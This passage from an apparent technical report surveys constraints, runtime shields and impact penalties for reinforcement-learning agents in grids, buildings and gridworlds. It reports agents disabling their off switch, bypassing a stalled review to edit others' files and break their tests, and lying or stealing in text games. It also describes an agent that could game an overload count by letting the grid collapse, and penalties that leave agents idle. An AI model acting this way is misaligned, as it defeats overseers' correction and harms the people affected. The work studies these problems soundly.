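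| Round | Multiplier *λ* | Overloads per week | Overloads above the limit | New *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 7.5 |

The multiplier approaches 8 and the overloads approach four. The multiplier's final value is the shadow price of the limit, meaning that allowing one more overload a week would save about €800.

A designer could skip the updates and fix the penalty weight in advance, but would have to guess it. With a weight of 3, the agent would accept nine overloads a week. With a weight of 12 or more, it would accept none and give up the €4,000 a week it could save within the limit. Even the correct weight of 8 would become too low if higher demand in summer raised the saving to 16*x* − *x*²/2, because the agent would then accept eight overloads. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based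 Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) describes the same dilemma for voltage control, and adds that too large a weight can discourage an agent from exploring. The comfort weight for a building is just as hard to guess.

An adjustable multiplier needs careful tuning too. With *k* = 2.5 in the example, *λ* jumps from 0 to 20 in the first round. The agent goes from 12 overloads to none, then keeps swinging between too many and too few. Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, note that Lagrangian methods often oscillate like this without extensive tuning. They also note that the method guarantees safety only once training has converged, so an agent learning on a real grid could cause overloads before then. If training then stops, the multiplier no longer adapts, and the agent may break the limit when conditions change.

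### How constrained agents did in RL2Grid

Marchesini and colleagues drew on operators' expertise to write two sets of constraints for the switching tasks. The load shedding and islanding set adds 1 to the cost at any step when generation falls short of demand, and another 1 if part of the grid has become cut off. The limit is zero. The line overload set adds 1 at each step for every overloaded line and for every line that protection has disconnected. Its limit applies to the total over an episode and was apparently 50. (The appendix gives the two limits the other way round, but 50 makes no sense for load shedding, because the first shortfall ends the episode.)

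Marchesini and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of PPO with each set on the 14-substation grid. The constrained agents were worse at keeping the grid running than unconstrained PPO and overloaded lines more severely. They also still often exceeded the limits. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the whole task harder to learn.

The limit of zero may have made this worse. The cost is never negative, so under the update rule above, the multiplier can rise but never fall. If an agent can't avoid some failures early in training, the penalty keeps growing until it far outweighs the reward for everything else.

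This was one algorithm on one small grid, so it doesn't show that constraints are useless for learned agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini trained Lagrangian agents on a grid with six substations, restarting some episodes from recorded situations in which an agent had acted unsafely. These agents balanced reward and cost better than ordinary Lagrangian agents, perhaps because they got more practice in those situations.

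### Averages that hide severe failures

An agent that meets its limit on overloads may still be dangerous, because the limit applies to an average. An agent that causes no overloads for 99 weeks and 400 in the hundredth averages four a week. It meets the same limit as an agent that causes four every week, but 400 overloads in one week could bring down the grid.

Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, distinguishes constraints by whether they limit an average or every possible case, and whether they apply to a running total or to each moment. A limit on an average total suits gradual harms such as battery wear, where one bad day matters little. For grid frequency, Jin recommends a limit that must hold at every moment with certainty. Such limits are harder to compute and can make an agent overcautious. A compromise is to limit the average over only the worst cases. The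 agent with one terrible week averages 80 overloads across its worst 5 per cent of weeks, so a limit of 10 on that average would rule it out.

Akter and Nazaripouya's results include a small example of an average improving while the worst case deteriorates. They trained agents to keep voltage within 5 per cent of its normal level on a simulated 13-node local network, then tested each agent in 50 episodes of 24 steps.

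| Agent | Voltage readings outside the limits | Largest deviation from normal |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.487% | 5.76% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.406% | 6.05% |
| Lagrangian constraint, with unsafe actions corrected during training | 0% | 4.89% |

The Lagrangian constraint made breaches rarer, but the worst one was larger. These differences are small and could partly be due to chance. The third agent trained with a program that imitates a human operator. The program simulated each action first and corrected any that would break a voltage limit. In the tests, the agent ran without this program and still stayed within the limits. It also had the lowest power losses of the three, so in this case safety did not reduce efficiency.

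### What the constraints do not cover

RL2Grid's overload constraint counts a line 1 per cent over its limit the same as one 80 per cent over. Adding severity to the constraint would be easy, but other omissions are harder to fix.

Neither set of constraints limits voltage, and the agents receive no voltage or reactive power readings. In Zetto and colleagues' experiments, agents that received only the line loads learned faster and more steadily than agents with complete measurements, and their best results were slightly better. But the Iberian blackout began with high voltage on lightly loaded lines, so an agent that monitored only overloads could have missed the danger.

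The constraints also don't govern who loses power. The simulator ends an episode as soon as supply falls short, so the agent never has to choose which town to cut off. On a real grid, an operator has to make that choice at this point. A fairness constraint on load shedding would have no effect unless the simulation continued past the first cut.

Ending the episode also stops the count of overloads, so an agent could in principle stay within its monthly limit by letting the grid collapse early. The reward for survival discourages this, but a designer who saw only the overload total might mistake an early blackout for a safe month.

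### Checking each action before it happens

Runtime shielding enforces limits without relying on what the agent has learned. The agent proposes an action, and a separate program, the shield, simulates its effect on a model of the grid. If the simulation stays within the limits, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield replaces it with a safer one. The shield checks every action, so even an agent that performs well on average cannot take one that fails the check.

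In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a two-level agent with a safety shield that looks one step ahead. The agent's upper level, a learned policy, chooses a general goal for the grid's layout, and the lower level carries it out. The agents trained on the 14-substation grid. Test episodes lasted at most 200 steps, or less than 17 hours if a step is five minutes. In the hardest test, Malik disconnected a line and averaged the results over 20 episodes.

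| Agent | Steps survived | Peak line load, as a share of the limit | Actions replaced per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the single policy's survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits, probably because of what it substituted for rejected actions. Malik's main text describes a search for the nearest safe action, but according to the implementation notes, the shield did nothing instead. The agent's only other options were to disconnect individual lines. After a line fails, doing nothing may leave the remaining lines overloaded, and a shield can't prevent that if no safe action is available.

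The two-level agent did much better, but the shield replaced only one of its actions every four episodes. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the policy. Malik did not report how the two-level agent performed without a shield when the line was lost, so the shield's contribution is unclear.

Malik then moved the agents to a larger grid without retraining them. All four versions survived the full 200 steps, so the test was too easy to distinguish them by survival. With the single policy and no shield, line loading peaked at 88 per cent of the limit, close to the full system's 87 per cent. The shield did help the two-level policy, which had a peak of 98 per cent without it.

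A shield doesn't necessarily reduce performance. On the small grid in normal conditions, adding one to the single policy raised both its survival time and its reward. But preventing bad actions is not enough to run a grid well. An agent that chose actions at random behind a shield survived only 102 steps, compared with 164 for the learned policy without a shield.

Looking further ahead seems to help. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller normally simulates ten minutes ahead, but when a line is overloaded, it also checks whether the grid would survive the next 40 minutes. It completed 706 of the 764 local runs with this longer check and 688 without it.

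The check's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. That controller's simulations leave out unannounced failures, so an action can pass and still lead to a blackout if a line fails a minute later. During the competition, part of the controller's software also estimated power flows from the grid's original layout rather than its current one, because the competition platform did not update the data it read. Full simulations then compared the proposed actions, which presumably limited the effect of the outdated data.

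Every check also takes time. The controller made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, well within a five-minute step. But real grids can have thousands of buses. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that software using full alternating-current calculations was still too slow for decisions within the day. Simpler calculations are fast enough to find overloads, but they ignore voltage and reactive power, so a shield that used them could approve an action that causes a voltage problem.

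### The N-1 rule as a constraint

Engineers already apply an older and stricter constraint to these grids, the N-1 rule, which preserves enough margin to withstand the loss of any single component. A one-step shield like Malik's is based on the assumption that every component keeps working. A survival score reflects the margin only when a component happens to fail.

Adding the N-1 rule to a shield would make each check much slower. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines and 62 generators, so the shield would have to simulate 248 failures for every proposed action. If each simulation took a hundredth of a second, comparing 100 actions would take about four minutes of a five-minute step. Faster approximations can screen out most of the harmless failures, but the shield could then again miss dangers that the approximation ignores.

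RL2Grid tests agents with random failures instead. Suppose one of 20 lines fails at random each day, and an agent has left the grid in a state where losing one particular line would cause a blackout. The chance that this line never fails in a 28-day test month, leaving the weakness undetected, is 0.95<sup>28</sup>, or about 24 per cent. An N-1 check would find the weakness on the first day. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend that future simulations test each possible single failure.

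### What control rooms use

Few of these methods have been used outside simulation. NESO's review of software that optimises grid layouts around the world found promising trials, but the tools were still confined to test environments or limited support for control rooms. A few operators were in the early stages of using machine learning. The German research project *InnOpTEM* includes learned agents among four approaches to relieving congestion, and its results also serve mainly as decision support.

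Some AI tools are already used in control rooms to give advice. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* gives the example of GridOptions, which recommends actions to a human operator at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, uses its Optimizer for the narrower task of activating control energy, the power that corrects small mismatches between supply and demand. According to Swissgrid, the Optimizer began as decision support and is now fully automated. However, it does not rearrange the grid as the agents in RL2Grid do.

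Software that advises operators can be useful even if its model is incomplete, provided the operators have time to check what is missing. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) presents an optimiser that proposes grid layouts to relieve overloads and leaves any further studies, such as of voltage or stability, to operators. They have little time for this. German operators typically spend about 45 minutes on the task by hand, and Belgian operators aim for less than 30, so the software must deliver its proposals within 15 minutes.

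Operators may also notice burdens that the designers left out of the objective. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) reports a test on data from 71 past days on the German grid. Operators who reviewed the proposed actions said some might not be worth the effort, for instance because someone would have to coordinate them with power plant staff. An agent acting alone would have carried out those actions anyway, because its objective did not count that work.

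## Impact measures and what the experiments found

Constraints and shields protect people only from harms that somebody thought to list. RL2Grid's constraints, for example, omit voltage. An impact measure penalises a controller for changing the world in general, so the designer doesn't need a complete list of harms. The total reward usually has this form:

total reward = task reward − *λ* × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

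Here *s* is the current state of the world, and *s*′ is the baseline state, the one the world would be in under some other course of events. The deviation measure *d* gives the distance between the two, and *λ* is the weight given to that distance.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why a penalty suits this purpose better than a ban. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out omelettes. With a penalty, the robot can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but saving a few seconds would not justify walking through a vase.

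### A robot and a vase

Suppose a robot moves on a grid with two rows of three squares. The top row holds the robot, a vase and the goal, in that order, and the bottom row is empty. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, each move loses 1, and the robot can keep moving afterwards. Going straight through the vase takes two moves and earns 8 points. Going round it takes four moves and earns 6, so without a penalty the robot breaks the vase.

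Now let *d* be the share of all possible states that the robot can no longer reach but could still reach if it had stood still. There are 11 states: five with the vase intact, since the robot may be on any square except the vase's, and six with it broken. The robot can reach all 11 at the start but only six once the vase is broken, so *d* = 5/11. In the table, *λ* = 10 and the loss is penalised once.

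| Route | Moves | Reward without penalty | States lost | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 8 | 5 of 11 | 3.5 |
| Round the vase | 4 | 6 | 0 of 11 | 6 |

The robot now goes round, and would do so for any *λ* above 4.4. The designer never had to mention the vase.

### The choice of baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. When other people or processes also change the world, the agent is penalised for those changes too. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Stopping changes that others make is called interference.

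The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to save it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Undoing the benefit of its own task in this way is called offsetting.

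The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for lifting the vase, and putting it back would count as a new change. To catch delayed effects, the designer also simulates what would happen if the agent stopped acting after the action. Otherwise an agent could drop a vase from a tall building without being penalised for the breakage, because by the time the vase lands, doing nothing would no longer save it.

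This baseline has its own flaw, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to open a door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the inaction baseline, it would close the door, because the vase would be intact if it had never acted.

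Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is welcome. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to prevent unwelcome offsetting. If the agent is rewarded for every moment the vase is off the belt, rather than for lifting it, putting the vase back would end the reward. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, adds that undoing a recent change is usually less harmful than undoing an old one, which other people may have come to rely on.

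Both inaction baselines also require a meaningful way to do nothing, which is hard to define for a controller that can't safely stop, such as one driving a car.

### Ways to measure change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned with very powerful AI systems, which might shut down the internet when told to filter spam. Their system maximises *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* is its goal, *R* is its impact and *μ* has the same role as *λ*. They cap *u* so that no gain on the task can justify an unlimited impact. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the system on.

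To measure impact, they describe the world by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One proposal is

*R* = max |*P*(*V* | on) − *P*(*V* | off)|

where *V* is one complete set of values for these facts, and the maximum is over all such sets. An AI that forced the world into one particular state would raise the probability of that set from nearly zero to nearly one, so *R* would be close to 1. However, if the AI shifted the world from a million equally likely sets to a million others, each probability would change by only a millionth, and *R* would be tiny. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work, but they tested none of their measures.

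Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, generalises the calculation in the vase example:

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum covers all *N* possible states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can reach *x* from *s*. It equals zero if the agent cannot reach *x*, and *γ<sup>n</sup>* if reaching it takes *n* steps, where *γ* is at most 1. With *γ* = 1, as in the vase example, only permanent losses count. A lower *γ* also penalises changes that make a state slower to reach.

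An older measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Its penalty reaches the maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty. The relative reachability penalty keeps rising as the agent makes more states unreachable.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in how well the agent could still achieve other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The total reward is

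*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)

In the vase example, suppose the three auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase, stand in the bottom right corner and stand on the vase's square. Each is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it. Breaking the vase rules out only the first goal, so the penalty is *λ*/3. With *λ* = 10, the direct route earns 4.7 points, so the robot goes around the vase.

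AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent facing shutdown could achieve more goals by disabling its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that.

The future-tasks method of 2020 starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want other things done in the same place later. It adds a reward for being able to do them:

extra reward = *βD* × Σ *F*(*i*) × *γ*<sup>max(*n<sub>i</sub>*, *n<sub>i</sub>*′)</sup>

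*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be *i*. The agent would need *n<sub>i</sub>* steps to complete that task from the current state and *n<sub>i</sub>*′ steps from the baseline state. The weight *β* sets the importance of future tasks, and *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − *γ* before that.

For example, let *γ* be 0.9 and suppose a future task takes three steps from the baseline state. If the agent's actions lengthen the task to five steps, its value falls from 0.73 to 0.59. If they shorten it to two steps, the value stays at 0.73, because the formula uses the larger number of steps. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, tasks that need the sushi have zero value whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In a world without chance, this method gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

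### Tests in small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small simulated rooms. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would stay stuck. In the second, it had to avoid bumping into a person. In the third, the right choice was to accept shutdown and leave the goal unreached. The other two used a vase on a belt to test offsetting and a pallet moving towards a person to test interference. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions.

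| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Offsetting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
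| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The agent with no penalty never interfered or offset, so a badly chosen penalty can cause harms that an ordinary agent wouldn't. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains. If so, AUP's advantage in these tests came mostly from those two choices.

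The successful AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the off switch. It compared acting with doing nothing over only the next step, and shutdown would have come later than that.

Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures in 2018, and their results mostly agree with the table. With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi under both relative reachability and attainable utility. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt in most versions. With unreachability, it pushed a box into a corner under every baseline, because moving the box in any direction already incurred the full penalty. The off-switch results differ from the table's. In their version of that test, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with the starting-state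 baseline, but in the table AUP with that baseline fails.

For each combination and each room, the researchers chose the penalty weight that scored best on a measure, hidden from the agent, of what the designer actually wanted. The results therefore show that a good weight existed, but a designer who didn't know the side effects in advance couldn't have chosen it that way.

In 2020 they used a fairer rule, choosing the largest weight that still let the agent complete its task. The table shows the average number of harmful events per episode. The last two columns come from versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, in which the agent collected coins and could trap boxes on the way.

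| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box trapped | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

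The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural network that estimated the values could handle it, but still trapped about one box per episode. Even the exact method sampled only ten future tasks at a time.

### AUP in SafeLife

Small rooms have a few dozen states, and most contain one obvious thing to break. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points by building or removing patterns and can destroy other patterns along the way. Wainwright and Eckersley thought at the time that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

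Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent next spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal from different situations, then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps while *λ* rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

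The side-effect score measured how much the final green patterns differed from those that would have developed without the agent. The task reward ignored green cells. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm, PPO, trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy static levels | 28% of PPO's | Higher |
| Build patterns, static levels with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
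| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells, easy static levels | About 75% | About equal |

Turner and colleagues suspect that AUP earned the extra reward because the penalty also guided its learning. A penalty can't raise the best possible score for the task, but neither agent had learned to play perfectly. The benefit varied with the randomly generated levels. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, AUP earned 98 per cent of PPO's reward but still caused just over half the side effects that PPO did.

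The experiments also tested a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. On two of the three static tasks, an agent trained with this penalty left fewer side effects than one trained with AUP, though it usually earned less reward. In levels where new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. The starting state is a poor baseline in such levels because much of the change has nothing to do with the agent.

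### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, each of which gives every possible action a score. The penalty is *λ* times the sum of the differences between an action's scores and those of a cautious default action. After each action, the program updates the weight:

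*λ* ← *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*)

*ℓ* is the most recently observed harm, *α* is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and *η* is the step size. This is almost the same as the Lagrangian update for grid agents, but it runs while the agent is in use. With *η* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.1, each violation raises *λ* by 0.09 and each clean action lowers it by 0.01, so *λ* settles when about one action in ten is a violation.

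The experiments tested the method on text adventures whose players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the game, and five copies of a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each action for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
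| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15 per cent target, violations fell by about two fifths with no clear loss of reward. The method also guarantees a limit on the violation rate, but the limit is loose over short runs. If *λ* = 1 always makes the agent choose the default, and *λ* starts at zero with *η* = 0.1, the violation rate can exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 steps and by up to about 0.1 points after 10,000.

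The update also needs someone to detect each violation, so it controls only harms that have already been defined. In these games, the default was the action with the fewest recorded violations, and a designer could identify it only by knowing beforehand what to count as a violation. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare disasters.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty on agents that do each other favours. Two language-model agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase, and each could edit only its own files. One agent always needed a change to a file the other owned. A reviewer was supposed to approve such changes but had stopped responding, so the owner could help only by bypassing the review.

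The penalty test used "trap" tasks, in which the obvious edit would break the software of a team that wasn't taking part, but a safe alternative existed. Both agents ran on the model GPT-6 Luna and earned 10 points for each test their own work passed. In the penalty condition, both also lost 10 points for each test that failed in an absent team's software.

Each condition had 200 tasks. Without the penalty, the owner completed a favour on 77.5 per cent of tasks, and 43.9 per cent of those favours broke an absent team's tests. With the penalty, the owner completed a favour on 70.5 per cent of tasks, and 24.1 per cent of those favours did so. The first percentage in each pair is a share of all tasks and the second is a share of completed favours, so counts are easier to compare. The table also includes two conditions in which the agents lost no points but received automatic reports on damage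 from the previous task.

| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report on which files caused failures | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Report on which exact edits caused failures | 174 | 36 | 138 |

With the penalty, harmful favours halved, while harmless ones rose by 20. The agents helped less often overall, but most of the improvement came from safer help. In one task, the owner raised a limit that every team shared when there was no penalty, but added a separate limit for the agent that needed it when there was one. In another, the penalty seems to have discouraged the owner from doing a favour that would have been safe.

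The agents in the penalty condition also saw a running record of the points they had lost, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the information. The two reports reduced harm about as much as the penalty did, without reducing help. The penalty also applied to a specific harm, failed tests, so it was closer to penalising a known harm than to penalising change in general. The results cover only one model, and the need for a penalty varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, caused such damage in at most 1.4 per cent of its favours on trap tasks without a penalty.

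### Setting the weight

A penalty weight *λ* that is too large can stop an agent from doing anything. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for reaching the goal was therefore exactly *λ*, so the agent never finished if *λ* was above 1. In SafeLife, agents became more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

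Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight *λ* and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already argued that this might not be safe, because the agent could go straight from doing nothing to doing damage. Suppose a safe plan earns 6 points with a deviation of 0.30, and a harmful shortcut earns 8 with a deviation of 0.35. The safe plan beats the shortcut only if *λ* is above 40 and beats doing nothing only if *λ* is below 20, so no weight makes the agent choose it. As the designer lowers *λ*, the agent does nothing until *λ* falls below about 23, and then takes the shortcut.

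A deviation measure that separated the two plans more clearly could help. If the shortcut's deviation were 0.60, any weight between about 7 and 20 would work. But the designer would have to know which plan was harmful to see that the measure needed improving.

### Choosing which changes count

How well AUP works also depends on its auxiliary goals. If the robot in the vase example had only the two goals about where it stands, AUP would not penalise it for breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues argue that goals tend to depend on the same things, so even random ones usually reflect some of the damage. In their crate test, five random goals were enough. In SafeLife, one learned goal worked well, but four or eight worked worse, which they couldn't explain. In some tasks, a random goal without the learned compression barely reduced side effects.

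An impact measure that counts all changes equally isn't neutral. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that slightly disturbs the Earth's motion, shifting the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, this is a larger impact than killing every human. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people which states matter most and giving those more weight. That would probably improve the measure, but it requires some of the work that impact measures were meant to avoid.

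Relative reachability and AUP also measure only what the agent can do. If an action hurts someone without affecting the agent's ability to reach states or achieve its auxiliary goals, the penalty is zero. Naiff and Goel cite another loophole, in which an agent builds a second agent to gain power on its behalf. A penalty on the first agent's power may not cover the second agent's.

### Predicting the alternative

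An agent can't observe what would have happened if it had done nothing, so it has to predict that outcome. In the 2018 gridworld experiments, the agents had a perfect model. A real agent's model will miss some effects, and simulations that stop after a fixed number of steps miss anything that happens later.

Comparing outcomes with and without the agent is harder when events are random. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room where a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere in that one case, and should not break the vase itself in the other nine. To do this, it would have to know whether the visitor would knock it over this time. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but this is impossible in a real room.

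Small actions can also have large effects that no one could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI whose choice of breakfast for an unpredictable voter decides an election. They argue that the AI should be held responsible only for effects it could have predicted, so their formula compares probabilities instead of actual events. An agent therefore receives no penalty for a side effect it fails to predict, even if a better model would have predicted it.

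Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if none does alone. For example, the thousand heat pumps that start at six in the morning each add only 2 kW to the peak. A penalty on each home's own contribution would be tiny, and the transformer would still overload.

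## Applying an impact penalty to a system that must keep acting

Most impact measures compare each action with doing nothing, which makes them hard to apply to a system that must keep acting. A robot in a small simulated room can usually stand still without harming anyone, but a building's cooling plant can't safely stop on a hot day, and a grid soon fails if nobody adjusts generation to match load. Nobody appears to have published a test of AUP or relative reachability on a power grid or a building. In the closest experiments, researchers penalised a simulated grid agent for moving away from the grid's usual layout.

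### A cooling controller with two possible baselines

Suppose a controller chooses a building's temperature for the next hour of a hot afternoon. It can hold 24°C, or save money by letting the building reach 26°C or 28°C. The designer adds an AUP penalty, which measures changes in how well the controller could achieve two auxiliary goals. The first is to bring the building back to 24°C within an hour. The second is to have enough chilled water left in a storage tank to provide cooling in the evening. The plant uses less of this water if the building is allowed to reach 28°C.

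| Temperature | Saving | Ability to return to 24°C | Cooling stored for the evening | Penalty with a 24°C baseline | Penalty with a 28°C baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24°C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 26°C | 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 28°C | 7 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 0 |

The penalty is the unscaled sum of the differences from the baseline, so 28°C scores 7 + 2 = 9 against a 24°C baseline. The controller maximises the saving minus *λ* times the penalty. With the 24°C baseline, it picks 28°C if *λ* is below 3/7, 26°C if *λ* is between 3/7 and 2, and 24°C if *λ* is above 2. With the 28°C baseline, it picks 28°C however high *λ* is set, because that option has the largest saving and no penalty.

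A designer could defend a baseline of 28°C, which the building might reach if the plant stopped, or of 24°C, which the occupants may be used to. Choosing between them means deciding whether the occupants are entitled to a cool building. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that impact penalties assume the environment already suits people. If tenants have put up with 28°C for years because their landlord wouldn't pay for more cooling, a baseline taken from past records would preserve the problem. Similarly, a baseline from an office built to the 1981 ventilation standard would penalise a controller for bringing in more fresh air.

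Two of the nine penalty points for 28°C come from the fuller tank, which is a benefit. Here the extra points favour a cooler building, but penalising a benefit can also push the controller towards a worse result, as the fairness terms that reward needless outages can. Suppose the controller could hold 24°C, run the chillers early on cheap power, save 1 unit and end the afternoon with 14 units in the tank. Nobody would be worse off, but the fuller tank adds 4 to the penalty, so the controller wouldn't choose this plan at any weight.

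If the penalty counted only losses, the controller would choose the early-cooling plan whenever *λ* was above 1.5. But removing the penalty on gains has its own risk, because agents with a losses-only penalty disabled their off switch in the 2019 gridworld tests.

### What counts as doing nothing

Since a cooling plant can't safely stop, a designer could define doing nothing as keeping the current settings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline partly because an agent that doesn't act then incurs no penalty. But a cooling controller would incur the penalty only once, when it let the temperature rise, and would gain the saving every hour. With *λ* = 1 and the numbers above, it would choose 26°C for a single hour. Over ten hours it would choose 28°C, which scores 70 − 9 = 61, while 26°C scores 40 − 2 = 38.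 With a fixed 24°C baseline and a penalty every hour, it would still choose 26°C over ten hours.

The same definition would work badly for power cuts. It would count cutting off a town as a change, and reconnecting it as another, but not leaving it without power for another ten hours. Penalising the harm itself avoids this problem. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a study of electricity grid and reservoir management, adds a penalty that rises more steeply with each consecutive period of cuts. The designer can combine this penalty with a strict limit on consecutive cuts.

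Another option is to compare the controller with a baseline policy that experts know to be safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest this, but warn that designing such a policy takes time and isn't always feasible. For the chillers in Luo and colleagues' tests, the baseline could be the conventional software's choices. Marklund and colleagues describe Kosoy's similar proposal to judge an agent against one that always delegates to a human. A penalty with a human baseline would require the controller to predict what the operator would do, and the baseline would include the operator's bad habits.

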